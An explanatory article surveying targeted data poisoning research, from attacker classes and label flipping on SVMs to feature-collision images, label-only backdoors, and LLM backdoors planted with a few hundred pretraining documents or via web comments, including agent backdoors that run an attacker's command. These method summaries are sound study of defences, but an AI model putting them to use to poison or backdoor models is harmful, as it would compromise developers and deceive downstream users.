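# Targeted data poisoning by adding, modifying or omitting training data

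## What a poisoning attacker can do to a training set

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Evasion, the other main kind of attack, leaves the model unchanged and disguises the input, for instance by respelling words in a junk email until the filter lets it through. The attacker has to do this again for each new email, whereas a poisoned model keeps its fault for as long as anyone uses it.

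According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first poisoning attacks came in 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against email spam filters. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes the spam attack. The attacker sent junk messages containing many words that occur in ordinary mail. After training on these messages as examples of spam, the filter gave ordinary mail a higher spam score.

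Attackers have these openings because model builders rarely make all their own data. They scrape web pages, collect reports from users and pool records with partners. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed to. In a set of 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images.

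### Training set, learner and test input

A training set S is a collection of samples. Each sample is usually a pair (x, y), where x holds the features (the words of an email, the pixels of an image) and y is the label. The learner is the procedure that takes S and returns a model h. A test input is an x that was not used in training, and h(x) is the model's prediction for it.

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) represent a poisoning attack as a map A that turns the training set S into a changed set S' = A(S). The learner then trains on S' and returns another model h'. The map may depend on whatever the attacker knows, including the learner and the test input being targeted. It also has a budget b, the largest number of samples the attacker may add, modify or omit. Without this limit there would be little to study, because the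 attacker could replace the whole training set and make the learner learn anything.

Gao and colleagues define five classes of attacker, written here with |S| for the number of samples in S:

- Add_b, addition: S' contains every sample of S and at most b more. In symbols, S ⊆ S' and |S'| ≤ |S| + b.
- Rem_b, omission: S' is S minus at most b samples, so S' ⊆ S and |S'| ≥ |S| − b.
- Flip_b, label flipping: S' holds the same samples as S, with at most b labels changed.
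- Rep_b, replacement: S' has the same size as S, and at most b of its samples differ from those of S. The new samples can be anything.
- AddRem_b: the attacker removes up to b samples and then adds up to b arbitrary ones, so |S' ∩ S| ≥ |S| − b and |S' \ S| ≤ b.

Modification means changing the label or the features of samples already in the set. Of these two, only label flipping has its own class here. Changing features, for example by retouching an image and keeping its label, falls under Rep_b, because it amounts to replacing the old sample with a new one.

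All five classes also let the attacker put the samples in any order, which is separate from adding, modifying or omitting them. Reordering is harmless for a learner that ignores order, but many learners process data step by step. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) includes an "order-only" attacker, who reorders correctly labelled data, without changing any sample or label, to lower accuracy and lengthen training.

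A toy spam filter illustrates the classes. It looks only at the number of links in a message and gives each new message the label of the training message with the closest link count. The training set has six messages. The test message has six links, and the attacker wants the filter to mark it as spam.

| Attack | Training set afterwards | Closest sample | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, ok) (2, ok) (5, ok) (8, spam) (9, spam) (11, spam) | (5, ok) | ok |
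| Add_1 | (1, ok) (2, ok) (5, ok) (8, spam) (9, spam) (11, spam) (6, spam) | (6, spam) | spam |
| Rem_1 | (1, ok) (2, ok) (8, spam) (9, spam) (11, spam) | (8, spam) | spam |
| Flip_1 | (1, ok) (2, ok) (5, spam) (8, spam) (9, spam) (11, spam) | (5, spam) | spam |
| Rep_1 | (6, spam) (2, ok) (5, ok) (8, spam) (9, spam) (11, spam) | (6, spam) | spam |
| AddRem_2 | (2, ok) (8, spam) (9, spam) (11, spam) (6, spam) | (6, spam) | spam |

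A single change is enough in most rows because this learner is very fragile. (The last row uses a budget of 2 because AddRem_1 can produce nothing beyond what Add_1, Rem_1 and Rep_1 can.) But the attacker who adds could have written any message, while the one who omits had only seven possible results, six single deletions and the untouched set. Omission succeeded only because a spam message happened to be next in line. If the second message had held five links instead of two, the attacker would have had to omit two samples, while one addition would still have been enough.

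A flipped label is a replacement that keeps the features, so Rep_b contains Flip_b. AddRem_b contains Rep_b, Add_b and Rem_b. Gao and colleagues regard replacement as essentially as powerful as AddRem_b, except that replacement keeps the size of the training set fixed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) rely on much the same fact in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They list six attacker models built from inserting, deleting and modifying, but omit the pairing of insertion with deletion because deleting k samples and inserting k new ones is equivalent to modifying k.

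That equation holds only if "modify" allows any change. A replacement uses one unit of budget in Rep_b, but it is two operations if the omission and the addition are counted separately. Budgets from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing what each paper counts. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) has separate classes for bounded changes, in which up to n samples may move by no more than a set distance, for removal, and for replacement. Its removal class also describes the harmless deletion of particular people's data from a model on request.

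### Nasty noise

Replacement has a forerunner in learning theory that predates the first attacks on NIST's list. In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) asked what a learner can still achieve when an adversary has tampered with its examples. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard model in which a learner sees random examples and must, with high probability, return a nearly correct rule.) In their model, m examples are first drawn from a distribution D. The adversary sees them and also knows D, the true rule and the learning algorithm. It then chooses which examples to remove and replaces them with the same number of arbitrary ones. The number it may replace is random, with an average of ηm, where η is the noise rate. Gao and colleagues describe Rep_b as essentially the targeted version of this model.

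In the earlier malicious noise model, which dates to Leslie Valiant's work in 1985, the adversary gains control of each example independently with probability η. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare this model with nasty noise in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*. Both adversaries can replace the examples they control with anything, but only the nasty adversary chooses which honest examples are lost. The difference between the models therefore roughly measures how much well-chosen omission adds to addition. For efficient learners, Blanc and colleagues prove that this difference nearly disappears if the learner must work for every distribution, but that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, it can be arbitrarily large if the distribution is fixed.

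### Where the three-way division comes from

*Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks* (Barash et al., 2020), which introduced omission as an attack in its own right, describes poisoning attacks as typically corrupting data by "addition, omission and modification". *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi et al., 2021) repeats the list and extends the omission attack to more learners. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg et al., 2020) uses nearly the same division under other names: injection, elimination and substitution (meaning replacement), each limited to at most k changes.

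The division of poisoning into adding, modifying and omitting data dates back to at least 2016, when *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* described poisoning attacks as altering the training set by "inserting, editing, or removing points". *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) uses nearly the same phrase. Much the same three changes also occur in data that nobody has attacked. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) builds its models of bias from missing data, flipped labels and fake data. Its example of missing data is a survey that bypasses low-income neighbourhoods.

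Yet lists of what an attacker can do tend to leave out omission. Even the 2016 paper includes only injection and modification in its section on attacker capabilities. NIST's taxonomy defines control of training data as "inserting or modifying training samples". Goldblum and colleagues sort attacks by technique, in a tree with a branch for label flipping and none for omission. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) assumes an attacker who injects points, and divides attackers further by whether they control labels, features or both. One exception is *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), which lists "training data reduction" as a less frequent type of poisoning.

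Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, probably give the reason omission is left off the lists. They divide attackers into those who inject samples and those who perturb existing ones, and they concentrate on injection because an outsider can do it without breaking into the victim's database. Omission seems unlikely by that standard, but so does modification, which they call less realistic and which the lists still include. A developer who used the NIST taxonomy to decide what to guard against would include adding and modifying data but not omitting it.

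### Goal, knowledge and labels

What the attacker changes is one question and what the attacker wants is another. Deng and colleagues make a point of separating the two. In principle any operation can serve any of these goals:

- An instance-targeted attack changes the prediction on one chosen test input and leaves overall accuracy about where it was.
- A behaviour-targeted attack gives the model one chosen trait or response pattern, for example a chatbot that recommends the same lender whenever someone asks about loans.
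- A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave whenever an input carries a certain trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph. The attacker has to plant the trigger in the test input as well as in the training data.
- An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's accuracy across the board.

Security writers often use coarser categories. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes availability attacks, which make the model less useful in general, from integrity attacks, which implant particular behaviour. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction without using those terms. Some definitions combine the attacker's goal with the operation used. NIST's account of targeted poisoning, for example, assumes that the attacker inserts the poisoned samples, so it excludes an attacker who deletes training data to cause one wrong prediction.

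Attackers also differ in what they know. Barash and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the exact configuration of the learner that will train on the data. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the exact configuration but may know the general type of learner, and usually plans the attack on a surrogate, a model trained in place of the victim's. NIST defines white-box attacks more strictly, requiring full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It also recognizes grey-box attacks, which fall between the two extremes. The success rate for "black-box" attacks therefore depends on which definition is used.

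An attacker's knowledge of the data should be considered separately from its knowledge of the learner. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) divides what an attacker may know into the training data, the model and the test data. Deng and colleagues build their paper on the first of these. A data-aware attacker sees the training set S before acting, while a data-oblivious one knows at most the distribution from which S is drawn. A data-oblivious attacker can still compose a harmful sample to inject, but it is at a serious disadvantage when deleting samples because it must choose which positions to delete without having seen their contents.

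Finally, attacks differ in whether the labels look right. In a clean-label attack, every sample left in the training set has a label that a human checker would accept. A crude label flip is not clean-label, since anyone who looks at a picture of a dog marked "cat" can see the error. Attackers who add or alter samples can keep the labels clean, but this takes effort, typically changing an image so slightly that its label still fits.

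An attacker who only omits data passes a label check automatically. Suppose a checker has approved every label in S. The attacker hands over S' ⊆ S, so the checker has already approved every pair (x, y) in S', and the features are also unchanged. Omission trivially meets NIST's narrower definition, under which a clean-label attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned samples, because there are no poisoned samples. If S had honest labelling mistakes in it, S' may have them as well.

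### Access and traces

Barash and colleagues count simplicity among the advantages of omission, since the attacker need not gain access to samples to alter them or their labels. Omission is simple in that the attacker has nothing to design or disguise, but someone must still be able to delete samples or keep them from reaching the training set. The 2025 paper that lists training data reduction treats it as a threat from insiders or the supply chain. Its example is a joint project to improve a legal language model, in which one participant withholds every document on a particular statute.

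Without a break-in, outsiders can sometimes replace or omit training data just as insiders can. Someone who buys an expired domain that a dataset relies on can replace an image by serving a different one from the old address, or omit it by serving nothing.

| Operation | Access needed | Trace left in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | A way to contribute: a web page that a crawler visits, a user account, a part in a joint project | New samples, open to inspection; a larger set |
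| Label flipping | Write access to stored labels, or a role in the labelling | Samples whose labels contradict their content |
| Feature modification | Write access to stored samples, or control of their source | Altered samples, often with plausible labels; differences from any earlier copy |
| Omission | Power to delete, filter out or withhold samples | No suspect sample; a smaller set, with thinner coverage where the samples used to be |
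| Replacement | Power to delete together with a way to contribute, or control of the source | New samples, open to inspection; no change in size |

How easily a victim can detect and undo an omission depends on when it happens. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that tampering with data during collection or in storage lasts until the victim rolls the dataset back to a previous version. If the attacker deletes samples from a stored dataset, a previous version exists, at least in principle, and comparing the two would show exactly which samples are missing. If the attacker withholds samples before anyone has collected them, there is no fuller version to compare against. The victim would have to notice that the data are sparse in some region and then work out whether the sparsity is natural or caused by an attacker.

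## Adding samples: from one crafted image to a few hundred documents

An attacker who controls the labels can change one prediction simply by adding the test input itself to the training set with the wrong label. A learner that fits its training data closely will then give that input the same wrong label in use. This fails if someone else assigns or checks the labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can get the same result with correctly labelled images. Their instance-targeted attack adds images without changing or removing any existing training data.

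One of their examples is a retailer who wants a company's spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't use evasion because it can't alter the competitor's message, but it can get messages into the filter's training data by emailing the company's employees. The attacker in their experiments knows the network and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but has never seen the training data. They consider this realistic because many developers build on the same few published networks.

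### Feature collision

The attack treats an image classifier as two parts. The early layers, written f, turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x), called features, that describe what is in the image. The last layer draws a flat boundary through the space of these lists, called feature space, and assigns a class to each side.

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to call a particular photograph of an aeroplane a frog. The aeroplane is the target, t. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph of a frog as the base, b, and computes a poison image p:

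p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when x has nearly the same features as the aeroplane. The second is small when x has nearly the same pixels as the frog, and β sets its weight. The algorithm starts from the frog and alternates between a step that brings the features closer to the aeroplane's and a step that brings the pixels back towards the frog's. Both terms can be small at once because f is so irregular that slight changes to the pixels can change the features a lot. A person sees the resulting image as a frog and labels it "frog", although the network computes nearly the same features for it as for the aeroplane.

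To see why one such image can move the boundary, suppose the last layer gives each image x a score s(x) = w·f(x) + c and classifies it as a frog when the score is positive. Before the attack, the aeroplane t and the poison p both score below zero. The poison is then added to the training set with the label "frog", and training adjusts w and c until s(p) is positive. The scores of p and t can differ by at most ‖w‖·‖f(p) − f(t)‖. So if the poison ends up on the frog side and, in feature space, is farther from the boundary than from the aeroplane, the aeroplane must be on the frog side too. Training doesn't correct this error because the aeroplane is not in the training set.

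### One image, then fifty

Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network that someone else has trained and retrains only the last layer for a new task. They used the image network InceptionV3 and 1,800 training images, half dogs and half fish. In each of 1,099 trials, they added one poison, retrained the last layer and checked a different target. The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Accuracy on the test images fell by an average of only 0.2%, from 99.5%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

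The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, which is consistent with the explanation above. But the 100% success rate was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 images, so it could fit any single odd image without misclassifying the others. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

The attack is much harder when the victim retrains every layer. "Poison Frogs!" tested this with a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Adding a single poison frog barely moved the boundary, and the network still classified the target aeroplane correctly. Retraining instead changed the early layers, correcting the flaw in the feature extractor f that the poison exploited, so the poison's features moved away from the aeroplane's and back among those of the other frogs.

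To stop the network from separating the target from the poisons, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from 50 different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at an opacity of 20% or 30%. This made it harder for the network to learn features that distinguished the target from all 50, and it often classified the target as the base class too. With 50 poisons at 30% opacity, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog. For aeroplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. These rates are less certain than those for transfer learning, since each point on the bird-and-dog curve comes from 30 trials.

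The blending also makes it less clear that the poisoned images count as clean-label. Shafahi and colleagues judged that a labeller would almost certainly still write "frog" at 30% opacity, but they found the overlay noticeable at 50% and admit that some of the poison frogs don't look clean. Such an image can pass a label check and still look odd to someone looking for tampering.

Later attacks relied on fewer assumptions about the victim's model and training. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, pointed out that clean-label attacks had worked only when the attacker knew the model completely, and produced poisons that also worked on networks the attacker did not know. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label success against networks trained from scratch, whereas the CIFAR-10 network in *Poison Frogs!* had started from pretrained weights.

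### A near-constant number of documents

Language models train on far more data than this, and much of it comes from the public web. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer, since hardly anyone could supply that much text.

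In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual data. They trained three models for each configuration, 72 in all.

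The poison was meant to make the model respond with gibberish (a "denial-of-service" response) after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. This is a backdoor rather than an instance-targeted attack because it affects any prompt that contains the phrase. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. They used perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

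With 100 documents, the attack failed on every model. With 250 or 500, it succeeded on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but with only three counts tested, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents at each model size. It could therefore rise somewhat as the data grow, though nothing in the results suggests that it does. According to Anthropic, 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, where they were least diluted. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

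In their other experiments, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made each sample less effective. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data.

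Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, gave a similar result. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. They fitted the success rate with the formula (2/n)^(0.9^k), where k is the number of poisoned samples and n is the size of the dataset. Under this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 samples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned samples needed for any given success rate by only about five. They caution that other formulas could fit the same points.

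### Where the constant count stops holding

The main experiment stopped at the end of pretraining, but developers don't release models at that stage. Souly and colleagues also tested how later training affects the language-switching backdoor. Further pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly. Teaching the model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, weakened it much faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia.

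A harder behaviour needs more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent, a model that issues commands on a user's computer, run an attacker's command after a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data and tested the models after clean post-training. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs, on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

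The two studies can't be compared by document count alone, because their documents differ in length. Documents in Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while those in Hu and colleagues averaged about 200, calculated from the paper's figures. The table converts both document counts to tokens.

| Experiment | Documents added | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, four sizes | 100 | 168,000 | No working backdoor |
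| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, four sizes | 250 | 420,000 | Backdoor at every size |
| Hu and colleagues, agent command, 4 billion parameters | 250 | 50,000 | 0.0% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, agent command, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, agent command, 4 billion parameters | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, agent command, 4 billion parameters | 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% of prompts |

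So the failure with 250 documents is less striking than it looks, since they held only an eighth as much text. The row with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison, and there the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts even with 32 tries at each. Some of that gap may come from the post-training and some from the difficulty of the behaviour. The agent figures in the table are also single runs. (The run with 250 documents used a different type of trigger from the others, one that was easier to implant at the highest dose.)

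At that highest dose, 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, the success rate with the easier trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Models of all three sizes had trained on the same amount of text, so this supports the idea that larger models are easier to poison.

For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the poisoned share of the data matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. In the simplest theory, the learner minimizes (1 − ε) times the loss on clean data plus ε times the loss on poison. For small ε the solution moves by an amount proportional to ε, and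 because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, the damage should grow as ε². The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples. In either case, a fixed batch of 250 documents would do less general damage as the dataset grew. A backdoor isn't diluted in this way because ordinary text seldom contains the trigger, so clean documents do little to correct what the model has learned about it.

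### Getting samples in

An attacker who adds samples doesn't need access to existing records but must still get the new samples into the training set. Anthropic argues that this has always limited attackers more than the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to get text in through public comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

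P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then replaced existing comments with their own in stored copies of such pages. Of these replacements, 71.9% survived extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality and language filters of one open dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

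This estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, and they acknowledge that some sites may block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal. The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, but the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length would implant a backdoor.

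They did test whether short texts of this kind can shift a model's preferences, by training models on question-and-answer pairs that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models kept less of the effect through fine-tuning than smaller ones, but Hu and colleagues found the opposite for the agent backdoor, so we can't tell from model size alone whether poisoning will last.

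### New content that stays in the data

Adding samples can also introduce content that the data never had, such as a picture of a frog with an aeroplane's features or a trigger phrase that appeared nowhere on the web before the attacker wrote it. Deleting documents cannot teach a model to react to a phrase that none of the original documents contain.

Samples the attacker adds stay in the dataset, where the victim can inspect them. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker has to commit to the samples first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the trained model. However, the samples can be hard to find. In the 13-billion-parameter experiment, about one token in 620,000 was poisoned, so someone reading documents at random would be unlikely to see a poisoned one. Automatic filters can search far more text, but would have to catch nearly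 every poisoned document to bring the count below what the attacker needs.

The crafted images, by contrast, are hard to spot because each looks harmless alone. Shafahi and colleagues expected an inspector to miss them unless the inspector knew the target or saw all the poisons side by side. Fifty frog images with the same faint aeroplane in them would be harder to overlook when seen together. A victim who later learns the target or the trigger can search the stored data for it, delete the samples that contain it and retrain the model.

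## Modifying samples: flipped labels and altered features

An attacker who modifies samples needs some control over the victim's own samples or their labels, but doesn't have to add samples to the training set. Flipping a label is the simplest change. Choosing which labels to flip is harder, because the effect of each flip depends on the others.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Researchers first studied this choice on support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) made a preliminary study with spam filtering and intrusion detection in mind. They chose which labels to flip by rule of thumb and proposed a correction to help an SVM tolerate wrong labels. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and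 Eckert (2012) formulated the choice as an optimization problem.

An SVM with labels +1 and −1 gives each sample a score f(x) = w·x + b and predicts the label from the sign of the score. Training minimizes

½‖w‖² + γ Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The first term favours a wide gap. The second is the hinge loss, which is zero for samples well on their own side of the boundary and grows as they approach or cross it. The number γ sets the balance between the two terms.

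The attacker sets zᵢ = 1 for each label it flips and zᵢ = 0 for the rest. Flipping label i costs cᵢ, and the attacker can spend at most C. Writing f_S' for the SVM that results from training on the flipped labels, the attacker's problem is

maximize over z: the loss of f_S' on a test set, subject to Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ C

When every cᵢ equals 1, as in the experiments, C is the budget b of the class Flip_b. The problem is hard because it nests one optimization inside another: every candidate set of flips requires training a new SVM. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert stopped an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core computer. Choosing flips one at a time against the current SVM doesn't work well either, because each flip can move the boundary.

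Their attack, ALFA, solves the easier problem of finding flipped labels that the original SVM fits badly and a retrained SVM fits well. No reasonable boundary fits all the flips if they are scattered at random, so the method favours flips that a single shifted boundary can fit.

To choose which labels to flip, ALFA lists every sample twice, once with its true label and once with the opposite one, and gives the two copies weights that add up to 1. It then alternates between training an SVM on the weighted copies and adjusting the weights to suit that SVM. After 5 to 10 rounds, it flips the labels of the samples whose opposite-label copies have the largest weights, until the budget runs out. For 300 samples, this took about three seconds.

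On an artificial dataset of 100 samples, flipping 20 labels with ALFA raised the test error of an SVM with a curved boundary from 3.2% to 32.4%, while flipping 20 at random hardly changed it. The researchers then measured how many flips it took to raise an SVM's error to 50%, no better than guessing, on ten real datasets. They also tried a "furthest-first" attacker, who flips the labels of the samples furthest from the boundary. The table gives the share of labels flipped on three of the ten datasets, with 200 training samples each.

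| Dataset | Boundary | Random | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | Straight | 43.7% | 27.1% | 29.8% |
| a9a | Curved | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| letter | Straight | 40.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| letter | Curved | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| satimage | Straight | 45.4% | 29.8% | 25.5% |
| satimage | Curved | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies, whether the boundary is straight or curved. Their figures support this for curved boundaries, but with straight ones the much simpler furthest-first rule did better on several datasets, including two of the three above. The correction proposed by Biggio and colleagues helped against random flips but did little against ALFA.

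These attacks need many flips, and the share of labels they must flip didn't fall as the training set grew. It stayed roughly level with straight boundaries and rose with curved ones. On a9a with a curved boundary, ALFA had to flip about 8 labels out of 100, 24 out of 200 and 42 out of 300. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, needed a near-constant number of documents for a backdoor, though results from three training sets this small are weak evidence about large datasets.

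*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) revised the earlier attacks and added new ones. One new attack, alfa-cr, temporarily lets labels take any value in a range instead of only +1 or −1. The attacker can then calculate how slightly changing each label would affect the SVM's error, and move all the labels in the direction that raises it most. At regular intervals, the method turns the labels that have moved furthest into real flips, increasing the total number of flips by one each time until it reaches the limit. Another new attack searches for groups of flips whose effects reinforce each other.

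All of these results are a worst case because they assume the attacker knows the learner and the whole training set. The ability to change labels is easier to get. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that anyone whose email goes through a shared spam filter can mislabel their own messages, and that some malware detectors ask users to confirm the detector's classifications.

### A backdoor made only of labels

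The SVM attacks were indiscriminate, and the three researchers who began the work soon turned to injecting crafted samples, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed that flipped labels can also serve a specific goal. Their attack, FLIP, creates a backdoor in an image classifier without altering any training images. They considered a victim who collects its own images and pays anonymous workers to label them.

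The usual way to make a backdoor is to put the trigger on some training images and give them the label the attacker wants. FLIP imitates the effect of that attack in three steps:

1. The attacker trains its own "expert" models on images with the trigger and saves their parameters along the way. The victim never sees these models or images.
2. The attacker looks for labels that would make clean images train a model in the same way. From a saved set of parameters θₖ, it takes one training step with the triggered images, reaching θₖ₊₁, and another with clean images and adjustable labels, reaching φₖ₊₁. It then adjusts the labels to reduce ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖². At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer.
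3. The attacker converts the mixtures into ordinary labels. It ranks the images by how strongly the best wrong class beats the correct one and flips the labels of the top m.

Jha and colleagues tested the attack with three triggers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's label to images of trucks carrying the trigger.

| Trigger | 150 flips | 300 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
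|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Small patches in the four corners | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Three altered pixels | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |

With the striped trigger, 1,000 flips (2% of the labels) lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.38% to 90.68%. Relabelling random trucks instead took about ten times as many flips to produce a working backdoor and reduced accuracy more.

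This attack works even though no training image contains the trigger. Jha and colleagues found that a batch of clean images with carefully chosen wrong labels can push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as a batch with the trigger. This probably depends on clean images having something in common with the trigger, which would explain why a trigger made of three altered pixels was much harder to exploit than one made of stripes.

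The attack's success also depends on the victim's model. On CIFAR-10 with the striped trigger, 1,000 flips succeeded 81.2% of the time with one other network design and 48.0% with another, even though the attacker had planned for each design. Labels planned for the wrong design sometimes still worked. When the attacker planned for the small ResNet-32 and the victim trained the larger ResNet-18, 1,500 flips succeeded 98% of the time. The same number succeeded 40% of the time against a large pretrained model of a quite different type. Knowing the training data mattered more than knowing the design, and the attack weakened as the attacker knew less of the data.

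A variant called softFLIP keeps the mixed labels instead of converting them. It applies to distillation, in which a victim trains a "student" model on the predictions of a "teacher" model. An ordinary backdoor in the teacher almost disappeared in the student, falling from 99.9% to 0.20%, but softFLIP's labels reliably gave the student a backdoor.

### Altering images to steer the gradient

Samples with altered features and unchanged labels can pass a label check. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to let one particular bag through. The attacker alters a few of the scanner's training images so slightly that a human checker would still give each one its correct label.

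The method, gradient matching, exploits how neural networks train. At each step, training calculates the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves the parameters θ the opposite way. If the attacker could add the target image xᵗ to the training set with the wrong label y_adv, its gradient would be

g = ∇L(F(xᵗ, θ), y_adv)

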